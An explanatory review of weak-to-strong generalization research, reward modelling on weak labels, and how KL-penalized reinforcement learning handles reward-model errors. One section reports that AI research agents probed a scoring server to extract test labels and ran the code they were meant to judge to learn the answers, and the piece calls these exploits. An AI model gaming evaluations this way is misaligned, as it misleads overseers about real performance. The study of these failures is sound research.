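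Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter chess student reached 44.1% accuracy when trained on filtered weak labels, compared with 39.9% when trained on a comparable number of correctly labelled puzzles chosen without the filter. Most of this advantage came from which puzzles the filter selected, because replacing the supervisor's moves with the official solutions on the same puzzles barely changed accuracy (43.6%). The filter favoured easy puzzles, but ease alone doesn't explain the result, since an unfiltered sample with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9%.

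With this filter, a bootstrapping chain of Qwen3 models that ended with the same 14-billion-parameter student reached 48.2%, compared with 39.1% for a chain without filtering. The filtered chain uses more true labels because it trains new trust functions as it goes.

### A search by AI agents

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a team of AI agents had closed almost the whole gap. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. The search took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

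The agents had no direct access to the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that compared them with those labels and returned a PGR. Each score reveals a little about the answers. If a test has 1,000 questions, knowing how many a model got right gives up to about 10 bits of information. Wen and colleagues accept that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods.

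Choosing the method with the highest score inflates its result even when nobody cheats. Suppose 100 methods are equally good, and chance moves the measured accuracy of each by about one percentage point. The top scorer will typically look 2.5 points better than it is. If the supervisor and the ceiling are 10 points apart, that adds 0.25 to its PGR.

Some agents exploited the scores more directly. They trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best, and used it to train the next one. Agents also changed a single prediction to see whether the PGR went up, which reveals the true label for that question. Wen and colleagues found that agents did this for the five test questions they were least sure about. In a separate coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and learned the answers without using the supervisor or the student. Anthropic disqualified the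 entries in which it found such exploits.

Results on new tasks are more informative than the headline figure. The researchers applied two of the best methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, allowing changes only to numerical settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter still twice the human baseline. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, performance improved by half a point, which was within the noise.

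The methods themselves give a better idea of where the extra information came from. One of them, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, treats each weak label as evidence and combines it with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the strong model, before any training, gives response A an 80% chance of being better, and the weak label favours B. If the method estimates that weak labels of this kind are right 70% of the time, the odds on A become

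4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.7

or about 63%. The student then learns that A is probably better, even though its supervisor chose B.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the strong model's activations for a direction that gives opposite verdicts when the two responses swap places. The search uses no labels, but it can't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. That step takes a single bit from the labels, but the method uses them more later, to choose and weight training examples.

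Both methods rely heavily on the prior, which may explain why they failed when they had little usable knowledge to add to the weak labels. Wen and colleagues say the method that failed on coding depended on the student's untrained predictions, which were much worse for code than for mathematics. In the Sonnet 4 trial, the base model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, because they asked only for an immediate choice between A and B.

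### What the PGR leaves out

The PGR becomes unstable when the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling, because a small change in the student's accuracy is then a large share of the gap. EleutherAI set aside four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect.

Averaging PGR across datasets makes the problem worse. If three datasets have gaps of 20, 20 and 1 points, a student that recovers half of each large gap but falls 2 points below its supervisor on the third dataset has PGRs of 0.5, 0.5 and −2. The mean is −0.33, although the student has gained a net 18 of a possible 41 points. Burns and colleagues report medians for the language tasks, which avoids this distortion but also hides datasets where the method fails.

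Another problem is that the strong ceiling is only the performance the strong model reaches under one training procedure with true labels. Burns and colleagues describe it as intuitively "everything the strong model knows", but training on a different choice of examples can beat it, as training on the filtered chess puzzles did.

Li and Cai show that training on weak labels can beat training on true labels for the same inputs, by offsetting a bias in the training method. Suppose a method halves every value it learns and the true value is 1. A student trained on the true label predicts 0.5, while one trained by a supervisor that labels it 1.6 predicts 0.8. The squared error is 0.36 for the supervisor, 0.25 for the ceiling (the student trained on the true label) and 0.04 for the weakly supervised student, so the PGR is 2.9. The weakly supervised student hasn't learned anything that the true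 labels lacked; it does better because the supervisor's overestimate partly cancels the method's halving.

The PGR also says nothing about whether the weak supervisor was worth using. In most of these experiments, somebody had a limited set of true labels and used it to train the supervisor, but they could have trained the strong model on it directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes the outperforming ratio to check this:

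outperforming ratio = error of the strong model trained on those true labels / error of the weak-to-strong student

Both errors exclude the part that no model could avoid. If the first is 10% and the second is 12%, the ratio is 0.83, and skipping the weak supervisor would have been better, though the PGR could still be high. The ratio can exceed 1 without any new information from the supervisor, because the student may learn from many more examples than there were true labels.

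A single average doesn't show which questions the student gets right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) looked at this in 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks, using the confidence loss.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
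| Strong model trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Right whenever the supervisor or the true-label model is right | 89.2% |

The averages give a PGR of 0.46. But the supervisor gets some answers right that the model trained on true labels gets wrong, so Goel and colleagues argue that the last row is the real ceiling. Against that ceiling, the student recovers only 0.33 of the gap.

Goel and colleagues then split the test questions by which model was right. Where only the true-label model was right, the student answered correctly 71.9% of the time, so it rejected most of the supervisor's errors there. Where only the supervisor was right, the student answered correctly 42.2% of the time. They attribute the second figure to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. This may overstate the supervisor's contribution, since two training runs of the same strong model would also differ on some questions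 by chance.

On the remaining questions, both models were right or both were wrong. The last row of the table implies that both were wrong on about 11% of questions. If their errors were independent, this figure would be about 3%, although some of the difference arises because some tasks are harder than others. A student could match the true-label model exactly, for a PGR of 1, and still get every question wrong that both models got wrong. The information-loss argument is most likely to be right about these questions, because neither the weak labels nor the prior led a model to the correct answer.

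Goel and colleagues found that students also improved less on tasks where their mistakes before training resembled the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Across 130 language models from a public leaderboard, they found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

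## Reward models trained on weak labels

Reward modeling is the weak-to-strong experiment closest to the information-loss argument, because the student that learns from flawed judgments is the kind of model that later scores a policy's responses. Burns and colleagues also got their weakest results in this setting.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" uses the private data on which ChatGPT's reward models were trained, in which people compared several responses to the same request. Students usually recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap, and almost never more than a fifth, even when supervisor and student were close in size. Bootstrapping through intermediate models, which had helped with chess, made no difference.

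An extra training step called generative fine-tuning did help. Before the student saw any weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of all the requests and responses in the comparison data, including the responses people had ranked worst, without showing it the rankings. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the strong ceiling the same step, and the PGR still rose by 10 to 20 percentage points.

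Burns and colleagues think the extra step makes the relevant concepts more salient, meaning easier for later training to draw on. They also point out that people or stronger models may have written some of the responses, so the student could have learned what a good response looks like from better examples than its weak supervisor could provide. Collecting responses only from weaker models would rule this out, but they left that for later work.

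Combining generative fine-tuning with early stopping raised the PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, about the level of the other tasks. The researchers chose the stopping point by checking the student against the true test labels. Nobody could do this in practice, because those labels would be unavailable in the situation the experiment represents. Choosing the point with the highest score on a noisy test also slightly exaggerates the student's accuracy at that point.

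Burns and colleagues left open whether these reward models would withstand having a policy trained against them.

### Results on open models

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the reward modeling experiment with public models and data. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised a Llama model with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supervised a Qwen model with 8 billion. They used six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained the supervisor on half of each training set with its true labels, then used it to relabel the other half for the student. The table shows the percentage of test comparisons predicted correctly after plain fine-tuning on the helpfulness data, averaged over three runs.

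| Models and dataset | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 79.3 | 0.32 |
| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 0.99 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 74.9 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | 75.7 | 72.7 | 79.2 | −0.88 |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | 71.1 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 1.73 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 77.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 | −0.89 |

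The PGR is close to meaningless for some of these rows. The Qwen student fell 3.1 points below its supervisor on HelpSteer3 and 0.4 points below it on UltraFeedback, yet the two PGRs are almost the same. The total gain in points is more informative. Over all twelve combinations of models and datasets, the students gained about 14 of a possible 26 points, a PGR of 0.54. Nine of the twelve students beat their supervisors. The Llama students gained 2.6 points on average, while the Qwen students lost 0.2.

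A PGR of 0.54 is far above what Burns and colleagues found, but these students may have had a head start. Burns and colleagues used base models, which had only been pretrained. Le and colleagues started from models that their developers had already trained as assistants, partly on preference data, so these models' priors probably included other people's preference labels. The strong model in Anthropic's project was also a base model, which may help explain why the hand-tuned methods there reached only 0.23. But Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, so the starting model is not the only difference.

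Le and colleagues were mainly interested in how reward models perform on a dataset they were not trained on. The Llama student that scored 75.7% on HelpSteer3 scored 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than guessing. They conclude that success on the training dataset can hide brittleness. That is true, but weak labels are not the main cause of the brittleness. On Anthropic Helpful, the student's supervisor scored 53.0%, and a strong model trained on true HelpSteer3 labels scored only 61.0%.

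Likewise, on unfamiliar datasets, students were on average 6.4 points less accurate than strong models trained on those datasets' own true labels. Training on the original dataset's true labels would still have left a shortfall of 5.2 points, so the weak labels account for the other 1.2. Most of the shortfall comes from differences between the datasets, which contain different kinds of requests and responses and were labelled under different rules. In UltraFeedback, the "true" preferences come from GPT-4's evaluations. Students also beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 transfers.

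Weak supervision can do more damage when the supervisor has to label data unlike what it was trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on clean photographs, then used its labels for corrupted photographs to train a stronger model. For 11 of 19 types of corruption, the stronger model performed worse than its supervisor. Human raters would be in a similar position if they had to judge responses of a kind they didn't know how to assess.

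### Staying close to the pretrained model

Le and colleagues improved their students by penalizing changes to the students' internal activations. During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same responses as the student, and the penalty grows with the squared difference between the two models' final-layer activations. The student can still learn from the weak labels while staying close to its original representation.

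With this penalty, students matched the strong ceiling on average, whereas students trained without it were 1.0 point below. On unfamiliar datasets, the penalty reduced the part of the shortfall due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. Too strong a penalty made students worse because they could no longer learn the task.

Linear probes hint at why the penalty works. Le and colleagues froze the Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3 and used true labels to train probes on their activations. Probes on the penalized model were more accurate than probes on the plain one, by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3 and 4.9 points on Anthropic Helpful. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels had therefore left less information about preferences in an easily usable form, which means a reward model can lose distinctions during fine-tuning that it had gained in pretraining.

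### Why preferences might be harder

Burns and colleagues don't know why reward modeling went so much worse than the other language tasks. Three explanations are plausible, though some have more evidence than others.

Preferences may be less salient to a pretrained model than facts. The gain from generative fine-tuning fits this explanation, though a leak may have contributed to the gain. The base model's weak preferences in Anthropic's trial with Claude Sonnet 4 also fit it.

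More direct evidence comes from a method that uses no preference labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model label comparisons itself. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels in search of a set in which the model can predict each label from the others. It also rules out contradictions, such as preferring A to B and B to A. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels.

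On Alpaca, a set of paired assistant responses, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way agreed with the majority of four human raters 68.0% of the time. The same model trained on the dataset's human labels, one per comparison, agreed 65.5% of the time. Prompting the pretrained model often did no better than guessing, so although the model already had the concept, it took a search to elicit it.

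The same approach works to some extent for moral judgments. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports that a reward model trained without human labels reached 71.3% to 75.4% accuracy, close to that of a reward model trained with them.

The method fails when the model's prior is uninformative about the rater's preferences. Wen, Ankner and colleagues invented a rater who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When asked which poem was better, the model did no better than chance at matching that rater's choices. Real raters' preferences presumably lie somewhere between general helpfulness and an arbitrary preference like this one, and nobody has measured where the ChatGPT comparisons fall in that range.

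Noise in the human labels is the second candidate. Raters disagree with each other and with themselves, so the "true" labels are partly wrong. This sounds like an obvious reason for a low PGR, but purely random noise in the test labels doesn't produce one. If a fraction e of the test labels is flipped at random, a model whose real accuracy is a will appear to have an accuracy of

e + (1 − 2e) × a

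With 20% of labels flipped, real accuracies of 70% for the supervisor, 75% for the student and 90% for the ceiling are measured as 62%, 65% and 74%. The PGR is 0.25 both before the flips (5/20) and after them (3/12). The noise makes the PGR less reliable by shrinking the gaps, but doesn't systematically lower it.

Consistent habits among raters could lower the student's PGR. Suppose raters favour a particular tone for reasons unrelated to quality. The strong ceiling learns this habit from thousands of true labels, which raises its test accuracy. A student with an excellent sense of quality would miss this gain if it ignored the habit, and it couldn't have learned from pretraining that these particular raters had it. Its PGR could then be low even if it judged the quality of responses better than the ceiling did.

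There is good evidence that preference labels are noisy. In Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, small models learned from some of the human comparisons in an Anthropic dataset and relabelled the rest. For the harmlessness comparisons and for the full dataset, larger models trained on the new labels did better than those trained on the human labels for the same comparisons. Keeping only the small model's most confident labels helped further. The small models had presumably averaged out some of the raters' random errors. The larger models were policies rather than reward models, and Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also used a reward model as the judge, so the result provides little evidence about rater habits that the judge might share.

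The third possibility is that a weak reward model's errors are unusually easy to copy. Response length is an obvious shortcut. In Le and colleagues' data, people preferred the longer response in 59% of the Anthropic Helpful comparisons, but in only 34% of those in RAIL, a harmlessness dataset. A small model can easily learn to judge responses by length, and so can a student trained on its labels.

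However, stopping training at the best moment helped less in the ChatGPT experiment than on the other language tasks, so errors that students learned late in training explain little of the difference. This measurement would not detect errors they learned from the start.

A direct test would replace the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, as Burns and colleagues did for science questions. The result would depend on the number of labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues found that labels from their search worked better in prompts than equally accurate labels with random errors, but their prompts held at most a few hundred examples (160 for Alpaca), which may be too few for random errors to cancel out.

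For the ChatGPT comparisons, salience has some experimental support as a cause, but rater habits and easily copied errors remain untested. Either of these untested causes would have the same effect on the published results, making the student agree too much with the supervisor and too little with the human choices.

### Selecting labels by two kinds of agreement

If some weak labels are more reliable than others, it may help to choose among them. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, do this for process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. Their problems come from biology, such as whether suppressing one gene in a certain type of cell changes the activity of another. Experts can't check hundreds of thousands of reasoning chains step by step, so the labels come from two automated sources:

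- A language model judges whether the step is correct. It does this three times, with different background information.
- Other models continue the reasoning from that step several times. The step counts as correct if at least about half of the continuations reach the known final answer.

A majority vote among the labellers decides each step's label. The method then measures two kinds of consensus. Self-consensus is the labellers' agreement on the step itself, calculated as 1 minus the variance of their votes. If five labellers vote 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, the variance is 0.16 and the self-consensus is 0.84. Neighbourhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps, taken from problems about biologically similar genes. It shows whether the labellers usually agree on that kind of reasoning.

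Each step is high or low on each measure, which gives four groups. Chan and colleagues draw from all four rather than keeping only steps that are high on both measures, which they argue are often trivially easy. They pick reasoning chains one at a time, always choosing the chain with the most steps from whichever group is furthest below a quarter of the total. They can also leave selected groups out of the training loss, so that an unreliable label has no effect even when its chain is in the training set. They report competitive performance with fewer labelled steps.

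Like a majority vote, both kinds of consensus miss errors that all the supervisors share. The accompanying theory excludes this problem by assuming that each label's estimated reliability equals its actual probability of being correct. The biology labels are also less weak than they seem, because both sources use the true final answer.

### Loss at the rater and loss at the reward model

In practice, a reward model is a strong student whose weak supervisors are people. Information can be lost separately in the human comparisons and in the reward model, though people who make the information-loss argument often treat the two as one.

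Because a reward model has its own pretraining, it can contain more information about human values than the raters' comparisons do. Before anyone trains a policy, it can therefore restore some of the information the raters lost.

Raters who haven't seen a contract can't tell a faithful summary of it from one with an invented clause, but the reward model receives the contract if it is part of the prompt. The same raters may have been able to spot invented details on other tasks and marked them down. If the reward model learned from those cases to penalize invention, it could score the faithful summary higher, and a policy trained on that score would learn a distinction that was missing from all the raters' comparisons of contract summaries.

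This can fail in several ways. The raters may consistently prefer the invented clause because it reads well, or pretraining may not have taught the model to compare a summary with its source. The model may also detect the invented clause without this affecting its score. Le and colleagues' probes suggest that this last problem occurs, since two reward models trained on the same weak labels differed in how much information about preferences a probe could extract from their activations.

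Whatever the cause, if the finished reward model gives both summaries the same score, the distinction is lost a second time. Better training could have prevented this. Once developers freeze the reward model and start reinforcement learning, its scores are the only way information from the raters or its own pretraining can reach the policy.

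## What policy optimization does with distinctions the reward model lacks

Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, so a policy may favour faithful summaries over ones with invented clauses before it receives any scores. The reward model may then score both kinds the same, or score the worse kind higher. Whether the policy keeps this preference depends largely on the KL penalty.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

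The training objective is the policy's average score minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. If the policy can assign any probabilities at all, the best one is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where

- x is the prompt and y is a possible response,
- π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference policy gives the response,
- π\*(y|x) is the probability that the best policy gives it,
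- r(x,y) is the reward model's score,
- β is the strength of the penalty,
- exp is the exponential function, so exp(1) is about 2.72, and
- Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective. This requires

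r(x,y) − β × log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

to have the same value for every response, and solving for π(y|x) gives the formula.

Z(x) cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the comparison in logarithmic form, which is equivalent to

new odds of A over B = reference odds × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

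### Scores as evidence

This has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the best policy as the posterior. For example, if the score r is the log probability that a response is inoffensive and β is 1, the best policy is the reference policy conditioned on the response being inoffensive.

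When the reward model is fitted to human comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model, a score lead of 0.5 implies that a rater prefers the leading response with odds of exp(0.5), or about 1.65 to 1. With β = 1, the policy multiplies its prior odds by the rater's odds once. With β = 0.1, it multiplies by them ten times, as if ten independent raters had given the same verdict. All ten factors come from the same reward model's scores, so an error in those scores is also counted ten times.

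*Differential Information* (Won, Lee et al., 2025) describes preference data as the information that turns the reference policy into the target policy, and shows that the ratio of the two policies' probabilities represents this information. If training doubles the probability of two summaries, the ratio is the same for both, so any remaining preference between them comes from the reference policy.

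### Ties and small errors

Suppose the reference policy writes the faithful summary nine times as often as the one with the invented clause. The table shows the odds that the best policy writes the faithful summary rather than the other one.

| Score of the invented clause | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the faithful summary | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.5 higher | 3.3 to 1 | 1 to 16 |

If the scores tie, the odds remain 9 to 1 for every β above zero. The policy therefore keeps a distinction that the reward model lacks. The information-loss argument rules this out if it treats the reward model as the policy's only source of information. But training doesn't strengthen the distinction, so one in ten of these summaries still contains an invented clause. A prior that favoured the invented clause would persist in the same way.

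*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five responses, whose reference probabilities are 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. The first three are acceptable and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. As β approaches zero, the best policy's probabilities approach 20%, 44%, 36%, 0 and 0, so the acceptable responses keep their original proportions to one another.

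Exact ties must be rare when a neural network produces the scores. In the second row of the table, the reward model wrongly scores the invented clause 0.5 higher, and the two responses are equally likely at β = 0.23. In general, the better response remains more likely only if the score error is smaller than β × log(reference odds). At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, an error of just over 0.002 cancels a 9 to 1 preference.

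These figures describe a policy that has reached the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance. A policy stopped early may keep more of its prior than β alone suggests.

### Without a penalty

If β is zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. Dymetman points out that when several responses tie for the highest score, every way of dividing the probability among them is equally good. A policy that always writes the faithful summary then scores the same as one that always adds the invented clause.

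The objective no longer decides between them, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse exact gradient training in which each outcome has its own adjustable parameter. For two tied responses, their equation reduces to

rate of change of log(p(A)/p(B)) = a × (p(A) − p(B))

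where p is the policy's current probability and a is how far the tied score exceeds the policy's average score. As long as the policy still produces worse responses, a is positive and the likelier response pulls further ahead.

Suppose the policy starts with 45% faithful summaries, 5% with the invented clause, and 50% poor summaries that score lower than both. By the time training has reduced the poor summaries to 1%, the odds of a faithful summary over one with the invented clause have risen from 9 to 1 to about 80 to 1. This helps here, but if the starting policy had favoured the invented clause, that lead would have grown by the same amount, so the reward is not correcting errors in either case.

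### Policies that a network can't reach

A real network cannot represent every probability distribution. Dymetman shows that maximizing the penalized objective then means finding the policy the network can represent that is closest to π\* in KL divergence. That policy may not preserve the proportions between tied responses.

In the five-response example, Dymetman compares two imperfect policies. One gives an acceptable response 93% of the time and keeps the three acceptable responses in the same proportions as the reference policy. The other gives an acceptable response 98% of the time but puts 88% of the probability on the third response. The odds of the second response over the third are 1.2 to 1 in the reference policy but 1 to 18 in this one, although both responses have the same reward. When β is below about 0.06, the objective favours this policy because its higher success rate outweighs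 the extra KL penalty. A weak penalty can therefore erase a distinction even when the reward model makes no mistakes about it.

*ARMOR* (2026) reports a related pattern in language models. As β increased, the divergence that the penalty measures fell sharply. The divergence in the opposite direction, which is large when a policy stops giving responses the reference policy would have given, fell much more slowly.

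### Searching instead of fitting

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the student fits labels on inputs that someone else chose. A policy writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common, so the policy moves toward responses that the reward model overrates.

Suppose every response deserves a score of 0, but the reward model gives a 5 to one in every 1,000 of the reference policy's responses and scores the rest correctly. The average error is only 0.005, so a student that copied it would do almost as well on a test drawn from the same responses. But the optimal policy under this reward model gives the overrated response 13% of the time at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.5.

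A student can also average out random errors over many labels for similar inputs. But a frozen reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so sampling that response again repeats the error and reinforces it. Searching for the top score also favours responses with errors that happen to raise their scores, just as picking the best of many training methods inflates the chosen method's result.

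The KL penalty limits how far this search can go, but it doesn't depend on where the reward model is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) makes this criticism and instead discourages responses that the reward model's training data don't support. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model itself so that it doesn't overrate unfamiliar responses.

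The misfit guarantee of Charikar and colleagues, that a student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount the two still disagree after training, doesn't directly apply to policy optimization. It holds for a student that matches its supervisor as closely as it can on a fixed distribution of inputs. A policy is trained to get high scores rather than reproduce them, and training changes which responses it produces.

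Dymetman's result allows a closer analogy, since the trained policy is the available one nearest to π\*. Suppose the available policies form a convex set that includes the ideal policy, the one we would want if the scores were correct. The geometry of the misfit theorem then applies to KL divergence, and the trained policy is closer to the ideal than π\* is. The guaranteed improvement is the distance between the trained policy and π\*, so a policy flexible enough to reach π\* gains nothing and takes on all the errors in the scores. Networks don't generally form a convex set of policies, so even this guarantee is uncertain.

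### When the penalty fails to contain large errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as true quality plus an error, and shows that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed, with a few people owning thousands of times more than the typical person, while height is light-tailed.

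They prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as you like. It does this by making responses above a very high score slightly more common. Suppose the share of responses scoring above any threshold t is 1/t². The table shows two ways to raise the average score by about 20 points.

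| Threshold | Share above it before | Share above it after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

If scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, a divergence of 0.08 could raise the average by at most 0.4 points. The formula for π\* also fails when scores have heavy tails, because Z(x) becomes infinite.

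If errors cause the extreme scores, the second policy in the table gains 20 points with almost no change in true quality. It behaves like the reference policy 99.999% of the time, so it keeps nearly all of that policy's distinctions, but it has learned nothing useful from the reward. Kwa and colleagues stress that such policies are only some of the high-scoring ones and that training may not find them. But they expect that if developers hold the divergence at a fixed limit, a policy will sacrifice quality to exploit errors more severely.

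The result is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises it without limit. If quality and error are both normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality.

Whether the reward model's errors are independent of true quality matters as much as the tails of the distributions. In one counterexample, true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exact for very good and very bad responses, but it makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2 on responses within one standard deviation of the average. These errors average zero at every level of quality. A response that deserves a score of 8 is eight standard deviations above average, whereas a mediocre response can reach 8 through an error of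 about four standard deviations. Selecting for extremely high scores therefore yields mediocre responses.

Kwa and colleagues also examined existing reward models. Scores from one 7-billion-parameter model, Starling, were approximately normal over 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. They searched for token sequences that Starling would score too highly and found one that scored about two points above a typical response. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points, while the KL divergence would be 13.35 because the chat model would almost never write it.

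This suggests that the models they tested have light tails. However, a better search might find larger errors, and a reward model's scores are only indirect evidence about its errors. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does. They also suspect that overoptimization in practice comes from errors that depend on quality, which would make the counterexample more relevant than the heavy-tailed theorem.

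### How much information a score can contain

Some distinctions disappear because the reward is a single number. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, make this argument with rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how much detail survives compression. If R is the reward and G is the guidance a model would need to correct its reasoning, then

I(R;G) ≤ H(R)

A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong has an entropy of at most 1 bit. In one example, a model has to solve 2x + 5 = 13. One attempt adds 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it, and another gives x = 3 without any steps. Both score 0.2, which doesn't show what went wrong in either.

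A pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit of information, when the policy solves the problem half the time. If the policy succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each reward provides 0.08 bits on average, and if it never succeeds, the rewards provide no information.

The bound applies to each reward, though, so information can accumulate over many responses, as it does with human feedback. But more responses don't help the policy learn differences that people care about if the scores never reflect them.

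To avoid the bottleneck, Zhang and colleagues train a second language model, the verifier, to write criticisms of each step. The policy retries failed problems with these criticisms in its prompt. All rewards still depend on whether a final answer or the verifier's overall verdict is correct. The table compares accuracy on MATH-500, a set of math problems, after 40 hours of training.

| Training method | Accuracy |
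|---|---|
| Final-answer rewards, more training steps | 74.4% |
| Final-answer rewards, larger batches | 75.2% |
| Verifier's criticisms converted into step scores | 81.4% |
| Verifier's criticisms given in words | 84.6% |

Verbal feedback helped, but numerical scores for each step had already produced most of the improvement. The verifier had no human criticisms to learn from, so its comments must have drawn on its own pretraining and on what it could infer from the final answers. Such a verifier gives the policy a source of information besides the original reward.

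*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) makes the more pessimistic claim that rewarding only final outcomes causes a model's internal representation to collapse. Its argument assumes an objective that favors keeping information that predicts the reward and discarding the rest. The paper describes this objective as a conceptual substitute for the loss that developers actually use. The formula for π\* suggests the opposite for the model's outputs, because the KL penalty discourages the loss of any preference that the reward doesn't penalize.

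More comparisons don't help if the reward model has no way to express what people value. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyse this for reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. Their upper bound on the policy's shortfall has three parts:

- β times the KL divergence between a truly optimal policy and the reference policy,
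- a statistical error that shrinks as √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons, and
- a constant that reflects how poorly the features can express the true reward.

Ignoring constants, 10,000 comparisons and 100 features give a statistical error of 0.1. A million comparisons reduce it to 0.01 but don't change the third part of the bound. A good reference policy reduces the first part, but in this bound it can't compensate for the third. Since this is an upper bound, a particular policy whose prior contains the missing distinction may still do better.

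Nika and colleagues find that direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, avoids this constant. Its corresponding error depends on how well the policy can express the ideal behaviour, and adjusting β can control this error.

### How training might strengthen a missing distinction

The formula for π\* treats the probability of each response as a separate quantity. In a network, the same weights affect many responses, so rewarding one changes the probabilities of others. If a policy uses one internal concept to avoid inventing details across many tasks, rewards on some of those tasks could strengthen the concept's effect on all of them.

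Suppose raters can check for invented clauses on half of the prompts, and the reward model learns from them to score the faithful summary one point higher there. On the other half, raters can't check, and the reward model's scores may be uninformative or wrong. The reference odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the faithful summary on every prompt, and β is 0.5.

A fully flexible policy can adjust its odds separately for the two kinds of prompt, but a policy with a single adjustable strength for "avoid invented clauses" applies that strength to both. The single-strength policy's best log odds rise by the average score advantage over all prompts, divided by β.

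| Scores on prompts raters can't check | Flexible policy, prompts they can check | Flexible policy, prompts they can't check | Shared concept, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 67 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| Invented clause leads by 0.5 | 67 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| Invented clause leads by 2 | 67 to 1 | 1 to 6 | 3.3 to 1 |

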